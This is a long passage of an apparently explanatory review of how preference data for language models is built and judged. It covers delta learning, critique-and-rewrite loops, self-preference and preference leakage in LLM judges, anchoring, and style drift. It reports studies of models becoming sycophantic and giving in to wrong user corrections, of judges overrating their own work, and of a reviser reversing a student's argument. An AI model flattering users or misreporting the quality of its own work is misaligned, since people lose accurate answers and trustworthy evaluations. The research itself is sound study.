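Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. A model is a vector θ that sorts points into two classes by which side of a plane they fall on. A perfect model θ* defines the right labels, and a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*. Let α be the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than chance. A student with value α₀ trains to prefer the labels of a better teacher, with value α_c, to those of a worse teacher, with value α_r < α_c.

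The derivation takes a few steps:

1. For one data point, the training step depends on the difference between the two teachers' labels. Where they agree, nothing happens.
2. Averaged over all points, the student moves in the direction v = θ_c − θ_r, with both vectors scaled to length 1.
3. The part of v that points towards θ* has size α_c − α_r. This is positive however bad both teachers are, provided one is better.
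4. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors. It does harm only where it lines up with errors the student already makes.

The student improves if the following quantity is positive:

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the error part of v)

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so the overlap is usually tiny and the first term dominates. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of random teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop in time, because the student eventually starts to learn the teachers' errors. The factor (1 − α₀²) shrinks as the student gets better, so a strong student gains less from the same two teachers.

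The weak point is the assumption that the teachers' errors are random. Language models train on much the same web text and often on each other's output, so they tend to make the same errors. Two models from one family may also differ consistently in ways unrelated to quality, and adding more pairs won't remove such a difference from v.

### Later tests of delta learning

Developers soon used the method in full-scale training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a later family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reasoning and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected reasoning. On ten benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Training it further to imitate the chosen answers lowered the average to 64.5, while using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9. This confirms that a model can learn from a comparison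 when imitation no longer helps, but not that weak answers are enough, because Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported results closer to the original claim in *Decomposing the Delta*. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on mathematics problems. Pairs from two weak models, with s1-7B's answer chosen and s1-3B's rejected, worked about as well as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a program had checked that the chosen solution was right and the rejected one wrong. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate s1-7B made it worse. When the researchers kept s1-3B's answers as the rejected ones and used stronger models for the chosen ones, mathematics scores barely changed, but science and programming scores kept rising.

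Lee and colleagues then varied which answer was correct. All the solutions came from one model, Nemotron-4B, and the base score in mathematics was about 71.1%. Training on pairs that preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one gave the best result, 73.0%, and pairs of two incorrect solutions gave the worst, 71.9%. Even pairs that preferred an incorrect solution to a correct one improved the score. They conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But some of the gain may have nothing to do with the difference between the answers, since deliberately wrong labels should otherwise have done harm, as they did for Geng and colleagues.

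Model size is also a less reliable guide to answer quality on some tasks than on others. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size-based labels with known answers. In the roughly one-fifth of pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the larger model was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning tasks. Training on one set of pairs, built from the answers of two web-search models, lowered the stronger Qwen3-8B's score on a test of multi-step questions by 1.3 points.

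Some failures come more from the training set-up than from the pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO run on Olmo 3's pairs that made a model less accurate. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. A mechanism for balancing the subnetworks' workloads had kept reassigning tokens during DPO. With that mechanism switched off, DPO made the answers more helpful and preserved the model's reasoning.

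The most direct challenge comes from Curci and colleagues, who took the prompts of a judged preference dataset made for the small model OLMo2-1B and had pairs of larger and smaller models answer them again. Training on the original data, which came from many generating models and a judge, raised OLMo2-1B's average over four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on data from a single pair of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a single pair of Qwen3 models than from the judged data, and three got worse.

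They trace the failure to the systematic differences in their formula. During training, the students learned to tell chosen from rejected answers far more reliably with single-pair data than with judged data, but their benchmark scores weren't correspondingly higher. For some pairs of models, length was an obvious clue to which answer was chosen. For two pairs, the researchers trained a simple classifier on formatting features such as bold text and hash signs, but not length. Given a random chosen and a random rejected answer to school mathematics problems, the classifier ranked them correctly 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

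This shows that shortcuts were available, but not that they caused the poor results. A further experiment makes it more likely that they did. Curci and colleagues drew answers from nine models in three quality tiers, still without a judge, so a given model's habits appeared less consistently on one side of the pairs. Three of the four students they tested improved more than with single pairs, but none did as well as with the judged data.

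The conflict with Geng and colleagues' results is unresolved. They found that 3B-over-1.5B pairs also matched judged data for OLMo-2-7B (55.0 against 54.8), a larger relative of the model that learned nothing from single pairs. The two teams used different generating models and students of different sizes, and either difference could matter. A developer who wants to save the cost of a judge should at least use several model pairs and check how well formatting alone predicts the labels.

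### Traits that no single pair shows

Some systematic differences between answers can't be seen by reading the data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, examined why Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model gives in to users. They asked it factual questions and, when it answered correctly, objected ("That's wrong!"). The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards.

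Half of the DPO data consisted of pairs with Qwen3-32B's answers chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. A model trained on these pairs alone wrongly gave in to user corrections 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Only 11 of about 260,000 pairs contained a user correcting a fact, and the model never gave in wrongly in those. The larger Qwen model is 22.5 times as likely to give in as the smaller one, and the student apparently learned this difference from answers about other things.

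Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. APO-zero and APO-down passed on the trait as strongly as DPO, but imitating the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase. Judged pairs from a pool of 23 models also produced a smaller increase.

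They did not test rewrites, but a pipeline that always uses one stronger reviser has the same structure, in which one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. A light rewrite keeps much of the original wording, which should weaken the effect. An easy way to check for the effect is to measure the reviser's unwanted habits before training and the student's before and after.

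### Whether the chosen answer has to be golden

DPO apparently doesn't need chosen answers that are better than the model's own. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, Tülu improved more from preference training with a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen ones than from imitating a 72-billion-parameter model. Once the chosen answers were about as good as Tülu's own, better ones added little. But chosen answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tülu, brought smaller gains than the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers would predict.

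In the bicycle example, a rewrite graded 9 replaced an answer graded 3. If the reviser had stopped at 7, the pair would probably have been nearly as useful for DPO. The developer would do better to use the saved effort to check that the label is right and that the rewrite changed only what needed changing.

However, a delta can't supply a fact that the student lacks. Training on a pair that prefers 1583 to 1682 teaches a model that the second date is worse, but not that the right one is 1582. The benchmark results are consistent with this. With the 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu gained 7.4 points in school mathematics but only 2.1 on PopQA, a test of facts about lesser-known subjects. When a model imitates an answer, or a judge grades against it, there is no rejected answer to cancel out its errors, so the answer's absolute quality matters.

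## When one model is critic, writer and judge

In many pipelines, the model that rewrites an answer also checks the rewrite for errors. Cayir and colleagues used Llama 3.3-70B for the critique, the rewrite and the verdict, and Self-Refine also uses one model for every step. This risks circularity, where the checks on an answer share the blind spots of the model that wrote it.

Suppose a model has learned the false date in the leap-year answer, 1682. It gives that year in its answer, misses the error as the critic, keeps it as the reviser and gives the answer full marks as the judge. All four model calls depend on the same wrong fact.

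Averaging several gradings reduces ordinary judge error, which is random, but it doesn't help when the model has a date wrong, because the model repeats the same mistake in each grading.

When a stronger model such as GPT-4-turbo rewrites Llama-3-8B's answers, its corrections can contain knowledge that Llama lacks. Llama can improve a great deal by training on them, even if GPT-4-turbo also checks the rewrites. But GPT-4-turbo will miss errors that come from its own misconceptions, and Llama will learn those too.

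### How shared errors get through

The argument against self-judging rests on the premise that a model judging its own answer lacks the same facts it lacked when writing it. An error caused by such a gap then passes every check, however many rounds the loop runs. Training on the result makes the error more likely in the next model, which may then write and judge the next batch of answers.

When the same model critiques, rewrites and judges an answer, it has already removed the faults it can detect before it judges the result. The faults that remain are mostly ones it can't detect, so it is probably less accurate at judging its own rewrites than at judging ordinary answers.

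DPO does little to reinforce an error that both answers share. The worst case is a rewrite that introduces a new error but still wins the comparison, because then only the chosen answer contains the error.

Simple arithmetic shows what a second judge can add. Suppose half of all rewrites are better than the originals and half are worse. If a judge accepts 90% of the better rewrites and 60% of the worse ones, then out of 100 rewrites it accepts 45 better and 30 worse, so 60% of the accepted pairs have the right label. A second judge then checks these 75 pairs.

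| Second judge | Good rewrites left | Bad rewrites left | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first judge's decisions | 45 | 30 | 60% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 60% of bad, with independent errors | 40.5 | 18 | 69% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 30% of bad, with independent errors | 40.5 | 9 | 82% |
| Accepts 90% of good and 30% of bad, with errors that overlap as much as possible | 45 | 15 | 75% |

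The improvement from 60% to 82% has two causes. An equally lenient judge with independent errors raises the figure to 69%, and the rest comes from using a stricter judge. A stricter judge helps even if its errors overlap with the first judge's. But a judge that always agrees with the first adds nothing, so high agreement between two judges is not in itself a good sign.

### Ten rounds of self-scored rewriting

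Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own answers as they rewrite them. (This is a third team whose first author is called Xu.) They define bias as the average gap between a model's score for its own answer and the answer's true quality:

bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of answers, E[θ̂ᵢ] is the model's expected score for its own answer i, and θᵢ is the true score. A positive value means the model overrates itself. A few large overestimates can cancel out many small underestimates, so the team also measured how lopsided the gaps between the two scores were.

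The six models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three open models. They translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, wrote texts containing about 30 given concepts, and solved competition mathematics problems. Each model critiqued and rewrote its own answers for up to ten rounds, and a rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. Bias grew over the rounds in all three tasks.

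In the translation task, a perfect sentence scored 0. A translation lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. An automatic measure that compared each translation with a reference usually replaced human scoring. As a check, for each of three models, one graduate student marked 50 Yoruba translations from before the first rewrite and 50 from after the tenth.

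| Model | Bias before rewriting | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The student's scores showed no measurable improvement in any model's translations. One rater and 50 examples are weak evidence, but the automatic measure gave the same result.

One of the Yoruba sentences is about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes. The student and GPT-4 both scored it −11. In two rewrites, GPT-4 changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but the translation still described four rats that had developed diabetes. The student again scored it −11, while GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

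Part of the growth in bias would happen even without favouritism. The loop keeps a rewrite only when its score rises, so some rewrites survive because of a grading error, as do some answers just above a threshold. The same can happen when a model picks the best of several samples. Llama 2 7B overrated its translations by 8.75 points when it wrote one per sentence, and by 20.9 points when it chose the best of 32.

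Selection can't explain the bias that existed before any rewriting. General leniency might, but another experiment makes that less likely. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini score 100 translations from a separate translation system, then paraphrase them and score the paraphrases. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations. Paraphrasing made the translations worse overall, yet all three models' bias rose. Something about a model's own wording apparently raises the score it gives.

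Whatever the cause, a high score that a model gives its own work at the end of a critique-and-rewrite loop is poor evidence of quality. This is another reason to have a different judge grade the final version.

### What a verdict from GPT-4 can show

In Refine-n-Judge's most striking result, GPT-4 preferred the refined answers to the best of ten new ones 98.4% of the time. GPT-4 had no part in the loop, so the model that chose the refined answers was evidently not the only one to favor them.

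The 98% win rate measures how consistently the refined answers beat the new ones, not by how much, so a small advantage in every pair could produce it. The refined answers had also been revised using feedback on five stated criteria, while the ten new ones were apparently straightforward replies to the question. Some of the difference may come from telling the model what a good answer contains.

The figure looks odd beside another comparison in the same paper, in which GPT-4 preferred refined answers to a single direct answer in only 84.8% to 89.0% of cases on three datasets. The best of ten answers should be harder to beat than a single one. The tests may have used different prompts, or the method for selecting the best of ten may have worked poorly.

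GPT-4's preference also does not show that an answer is correct, because GPT-4 will pass a false statement from Llama if it makes the same error. On the acronym task, which had checkable answers, the gain over direct answers was only about six points.

In the tests on trained models, Llama 3.3-70B preferred the models trained on its refined answers more often than GPT-4, Gemini and Claude did on average. The difference was about seven points for the 8B models and three for the 70B models. If the outside judges are fair, using Llama as the judge inflated the result by roughly that much, but most of the preference remained with the outside judges.

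### Preference leakage between related models

In the 8B comparison, Llama 3.3-70B judged a smaller model's answers rather than its own, but the smaller model had trained on Llama 3.3-70B's rewrites. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this situation, in which a judge favours a student model because the student learned from the judge or a related model.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A separate copy of a small model was then trained on each set of answers with SFT, and the three large models judged the copies against each other. If the judges were impartial, the win rate of the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers would not depend much on whether GPT-4o or Gemini was judging.

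The leakage score measures how much a student's win rate depends on whether its own teacher is the judge. For each student, it takes the win rate given by the student's own teacher, subtracts the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student, and divides by that average. The score is the mean of this value over the two students. Suppose each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the rival teacher gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%.

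For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. If both teachers favored their own students equally, each student would win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 38% of those judged by the other. Li and colleagues then used the same two teachers to vary how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data.

| Relation between data writer and judge | Leakage score (%) |
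|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Data writer had trained on the judge's answers (same prompts) | 19.3 |
| Data writer had trained on the judge's answers (new prompts) | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

Passing the data through an intermediate model hardly reduced the effect. A developer who uses an open model as the reviser may therefore choose a judge related to that model without knowing it, since few companies disclose whose answers they trained their models on.

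When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as random guessing or worse, so they did not seem to recognise them. The answers did carry traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to tell which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test, using another model to remove those stylistic traces cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

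Models from different companies did not always give different verdicts. For students of GPT-4o and Llama, the leakage score was −0.1% when the small model was Mistral and 1.7% when it was Qwen. It may be that neither judge favours its own student. Both judges could also favour the same features, in which case swapping them changes nothing and the score can't detect the shared preference. The second possibility matters for a pipeline that uses GPT-4o to check Llama's rewrites.

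The score also depends on the type of training. With DPO it was 5.2%, but in that test the teachers only chose between two answers the student had written. In a critique-and-rewrite pipeline, the reviser also writes the chosen answer, so more of its style enters the data, and the low DPO figure may not carry over.

### Separating self-preference from quality

A model that rates its own answers highly may in fact write better answers. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) found both good quality and bias in a task much like writing critiques, in which OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on students' descriptions of short programs. Three people who did not know the source gave o1's feedback an average of 8.5 out of 10, and only two assistants scored higher. When o1 scored the feedback, it rated its own higher than the human raters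 did and the assistants' lower. It correctly rated its feedback as better than average but exaggerated the difference.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used regression to separate the two. In simplified form, their model is:

judge's score = a + b · human score + c · (own answer) + d · (answer from the same family)

Each term in brackets is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. The values of a and b account for a judge being more lenient than people or less sensitive to quality. After that adjustment, c is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers, and d is the extra credit it gives answers from related models. The full version also adjusts for the aspect of quality being judged, such as completeness or faithfulness.

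Nine models answered 596 prompts and judged all the answers, and three trained people also scored each answer. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their families. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The effects were small. Some were around 0.02, when average scores were mostly between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is still enough to change the order of two good models, or of an answer and its light rewrite. The regression used to measure these effects treats human scores as the truth, so if a judge writes in a style that it likes more than people do, this will count as self-preference.

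*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used the most judges of these comparisons. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers out of 10. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average grades differed by no more than 0.25. Each model then compared its own answer with equally good ones, once in each order.

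Self-preference is the share of comparisons in which a model picks its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often the model picks a given answer both times when neither answer is its own. The table shows four of the models, with figures in per cent and the difference in percentage points. The last column shows how often each model picked the better answer when the grades were at least 2.5 apart.

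| Judge | Picks own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Picks clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | +30.7 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6 | 34.1 | +22.6 | 82 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5 | 37.1 | +2.4 | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 42.2 | −22.9 | 84 |

Eight of the twenty models favoured themselves, nine favoured other models and three were close to neutral. Accurate judges were often biased too. Of the thirteen models that picked the clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points and four favoured others by more than 8. The quality of a model's own answers didn't predict its bias.

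Subtracting the baseline probably doesn't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline counts each pair of outside answers from both sides, so it mainly measures how consistently a judge chooses. A judge that prefers bullet points will still appear to favour itself if its own answers are full of them. This hardly matters for a rewriting pipeline, because the reviser's text gets an unearned advantage either way. A more serious weakness is that the definition of equal quality depends on two other language models, whose decisions matched human ones in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

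The size of self-preference, and sometimes whether it appears at all, depends on what researchers control for. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own answers 1.09 points higher than other models' answers, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences. By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that self-preference on medical answers was not explained by answer quality, position or knowledge of the author's identity.

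*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a useful control for hard questions, where a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot identify the right one. The test compares how often the judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a wrong answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

This control is right for measuring favouritism, but it removes what makes a pipeline circular. A judge with no self-preference can still accept 1682 because it has learned the wrong date. Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to mark itself down wouldn't help, because being hard on its own style doesn't correct its knowledge of history. Finding no self-preference in a judge therefore rules out only one cause of shared errors.

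### When the judge sees an earlier score

The prompt can also make a judge's scores less independent. Some loops keep earlier scores in the conversation, so the next judge sees them before grading the rewrite. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 20 fixed texts, with scores from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave its attempt number and a random previous score below 4.

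Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this information than without it. GPT-4.1's average score fell by 0.41 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.71. With a pass mark of 4, the share of texts that passed fell by 14 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 22 for Claude. The prompt also contained the attempt number and the word "revision", so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect.

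This works against rewrites, whereas self-preference tends to favour them, but the two effects don't usefully cancel out. The second judge's errors depend on the first judge's, so the second judgement adds less information. In a set of 222 marketing messages that an earlier classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. Among 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, showing GPT-4.1 a false earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

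Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict prevented this loss of accuracy on the correctly labelled messages, but it did not reduce the effect on numerical scores in the one scoring task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step increased the effect on scores. The simplest remedy is to leave earlier scores, labels and attempt numbers out of the judge's prompt.

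### Ways out of the circle

Defenders of self-judging point out that judging can be easier than writing. A model may fail to include 30 concepts in a text and still be able to check which ones are missing. A judge also doesn't have to be very good to help. The one in the example above accepted 60% of bad rewrites but still raised the share of correct labels from 50% to 60%.

This reply is strongest when the difference between two answers is large. In repeated comparisons, Refine-n-Judge's judge always preferred the first rewrite to the original, and many of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested could pick the clearly better answer. The reply is weaker for small differences and for facts the model doesn't know. Even checking whether a text includes every required concept is harder than it seems. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's own estimates of how many texts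 did so rose much faster than the true number.

Larger models may be less prone to the problem. When Xu and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2, the 70B model's bias levelled off after about five rounds of translation, while the 7B and 13B models' bias kept growing. This is consistent with the 2026 result that capable judges can still be biased, because a larger model may overestimate its work less and still choose its own answer when two are equally good. But the comparison covers only three sizes of one old model, so it is weak evidence that scale will solve the problem.

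Outside feedback works better than self-criticism. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' own feedback with feedback from InstructScore, a model that compares a translation with a reference and marks the place, type and severity of each error, but doesn't supply the correction. With this feedback, GPT-4 changed rats to mice and corrected their medical history in its first rewrite, then gave their age as four months in the second. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then −1. GPT-4 could already produce a good translation, but its own feedback had not identified the errors.

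InstructScore had access to a reference translation, which developers making new training data usually don't have. They can use program tests and retrieved documents instead, since these don't inherit the writer's misconceptions.

Where no such check exists, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend a panel of judges from several model families. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference with a single judge, which compared two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of those five comparisons decided the winner. This cut the bias by 31.5% on average across four strongly biased models, though most of the reduction came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Judging each criterion separately can weaken the influence of style, but it doesn't supply facts the judge lacks, such as a correct date.

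Choosing a judge from another family doesn't guarantee independent errors, as the missing leakage between GPT-4o and Llama suggests. A developer can measure the overlap on a few hundred rewrites whose quality people or tests have established, by checking what share of the bad rewrites accepted by one judge the other also accepts. Suppose the second judge in the earlier example still accepts 90% of good rewrites and 30% of all bad ones, but accepts 45% of the bad ones that the first judge accepted. The two judges together then produce 75% correct labels, not the 82% that the developer would expect from their separate error rates.

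## How rewriting changes length, formatting and variety

Rewriting can change an answer in ways unrelated to the fault the critic found. Style drift is an unrequested change in length, formatting, tone or variety that builds up through rewriting or training. The reviser adds its own stylistic patterns, the judge may score answers with them higher, and preference training exaggerates whatever feature separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

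### Habits of the reviser

In the Paris restaurant example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, changing a 2 to a 3 would have corrected the original answer. GPT-4-turbo's rewrite increased the length from 140 words to about 170. The concluding paragraph grew from 37 words to 67, mostly because GPT-4-turbo added praise for Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital" and repeated that the example is relevant. The prompt asked for engaging text, which explains some of the additions.

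One published example is weak evidence of how often this happens. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied 86 essays that students had written about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A human expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. This is close to a critique-and-rewrite pipeline with a human critic, but it also includes a human revision of every draft based on the same comments, which such pipelines normally lack.

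The students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. When the models made a general revision, they used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Even when told to make only minimal edits, they used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The researchers also converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, regardless of the model.

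Rewriting sometimes changed the argument. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because their perks did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reason so that it no longer supports the conclusion.

All the essays deal with one topic, and these measurements show how much the text changed, not whether it improved. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that AI editing does not make human text resemble AI-generated text in style. The largest effect of editing was to lower the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, by 3.1 standard deviations. These are standard deviations of the changes themselves, so if the changes are normally distributed, the share fell in about 99.9%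 of the documents. But the models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested added nouns and adjectives and cut pronouns and determiners, which should raise the share of content words. The changes therefore seem to depend on the model and the prompt, so a developer has to measure them in each case.

### What judges reward

A common worry is that judges prefer longer answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures this as a difference in accuracy:

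length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second has a length bias of 20 percentage points. A judge that ignores length has a bias of about zero, if the two sets of pairs are equally hard.

Longer answers usually contain more information, and judges may be responding to that. The same paper tested judges on answers to questions about images. The more informative answer was the worse one in 32% of the original pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised the 32% to 50%, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. Always picking the more informative answer would have scored 68% and 50%, so the judges did little better than that rule.

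Some recent text judges seem less likely to reward padding. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pad 50 good answers with unnecessary words. Using a detailed rubric, GPT-4o then gave the originals an average of 9.12 out of 10 and the padded versions 8.78. Most of the other five judges also scored the padded versions slightly lower. But the originals scored so close to the maximum that the test could hardly have revealed a preference for padding. The judges also scored answers one at a time, whereas earlier studies of judge bias mostly used direct comparisons, which preference pairs require.

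In Refine-n-Judge, the judge's criteria include conciseness, and the judge limited the drift toward longer answers. In one example from Cayir and colleagues, a user asks for one sentence about what summer means. The first rewrite mentions warmth, long days and outdoor activities, the next adds nature in bloom, and another adds the scent of flowers. The judge rejected this last addition, while a loop without a judge kept adding detail. The paper's evidence that answers grow wordier without a judge is an example like this, not average lengths. The paper does report a measurement for the judged loop, which shortened deliberately wordy answers by 52%.

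### What preference training exaggerates

Geng and colleagues isolated the effect of training by controlling the number of sections with bold headings in each answer. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which averaged 5.9 such sections per answer.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
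| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three sections brought its section count down towards three. DPO training that preferred three sections to two set no such target, because the model could lower the loss by raising the probability of more headings relative to fewer. After DPO, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Imitation can also overshoot, as training on answers with nine sections led to 24.6 sections per answer.

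When both answers in a pair had three sections, the number of sections the model wrote hardly changed, even though every training answer had fewer sections than the model normally wrote. The extreme result for preferring three sections over two comes from pairs built to differ only in section count. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways, so each difference probably has a smaller effect.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how answer length changes with more realistic data. The table gives the average change, in characters, for four training methods. KTO-pair is another preference loss.

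| Training method | CLAIR rewrites | On-policy judged | Off-policy judged | Stronger preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +966 | +341 | −158 | +597 |
| APO-zero | +520 | +484 | −395 | +243 |
| KTO-pair | +160 | +452 | −437 | +153 |
| SFT on chosen answers | +6,108 | +156 | +12,669 | +1,883 |

DPO on CLAIR's rewrites made answers 966 characters longer, roughly another long paragraph. DPO on the on-policy judged data added 341 characters. Llama wrote both answers in each of those pairs, which suggests that a judge can make answers longer without a reviser. The judge's prompt asked for the clearest, most correct and most engaging answer and did not mention length. On the off-policy data, all three preference losses in the table made answers shorter, so preference training does not lengthen answers by itself.

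The two largest SFT figures are too big to come from copying slightly longer answers. The researchers cut training answers off at 512 tokens, and a model trained on answers without endings may not learn to stop. This explanation is only a guess, but developers can't assume that SFT keeps length under control.

### Chains of rewrites

An answer does not necessarily get longer with every round of rewriting. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models rewrote a text in a chain, each starting from the previous version. Along the chain, the toxicity, positivity and difficulty of the texts moved towards particular levels, called attractors.

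An invented rule for length shows how an attractor works. Suppose each rewrite has 200 words plus half the length of the previous version:

new length = 200 + 0.5 × old length

If each rewrite moves an answer's length halfway to 400 words, a 100-word answer grows to 250 words, then 325, then about 363. An 800-word answer shrinks to 600, then 500, then 450. After a few rounds, all the answers are about the same length, however long an answer each question needs.

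Wording can settle in a similar way. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing tends to alternate between two versions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chains usually reach a fixed text or a short cycle if the model always picks the most probable next token. The same input then always produces the same output, so the chain repeats once an earlier version returns.

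Evidence is mixed on whether repeated rewriting preserves meaning. In the paraphrasing experiments, similarity to the original dropped at the first rewrite and then mostly held steady. But *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found rapid losses of wording and meaning when models rephrased 30 documents, despite a prompt to preserve the full meaning. The loss was greatest when Llama, Mistral and Gemma worked on the same chain, particularly after 100 rounds. This is a reason for caution about Cayir and colleagues' suggestion to change revisers late in a loop, although their loops stop after at most ten rounds.

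In these chains, each model worked from the latest text alone. A reviser in a critique-and-rewrite pipeline also reads the original prompt, so it can put back something the user asked for that an earlier rewrite dropped, but it can't restore a correct detail that appeared only in the lost version. A short loop with a judge therefore probably loses less meaning than the chain experiments suggest. Their results on style carry over better, because users rarely specify how long or how formal an answer should be. Most pipelines rewrite an answer only once or twice, so the drop at the first rewrite matters more than what happens after 100 rounds.

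### Sameness and model collapse

A judge that reads two answers at a time can't detect that thousands of answers have become alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. The same could happen in a preference dataset, where each rewrite is the better answer in its pair but all the rewrites share the same layout and tone.

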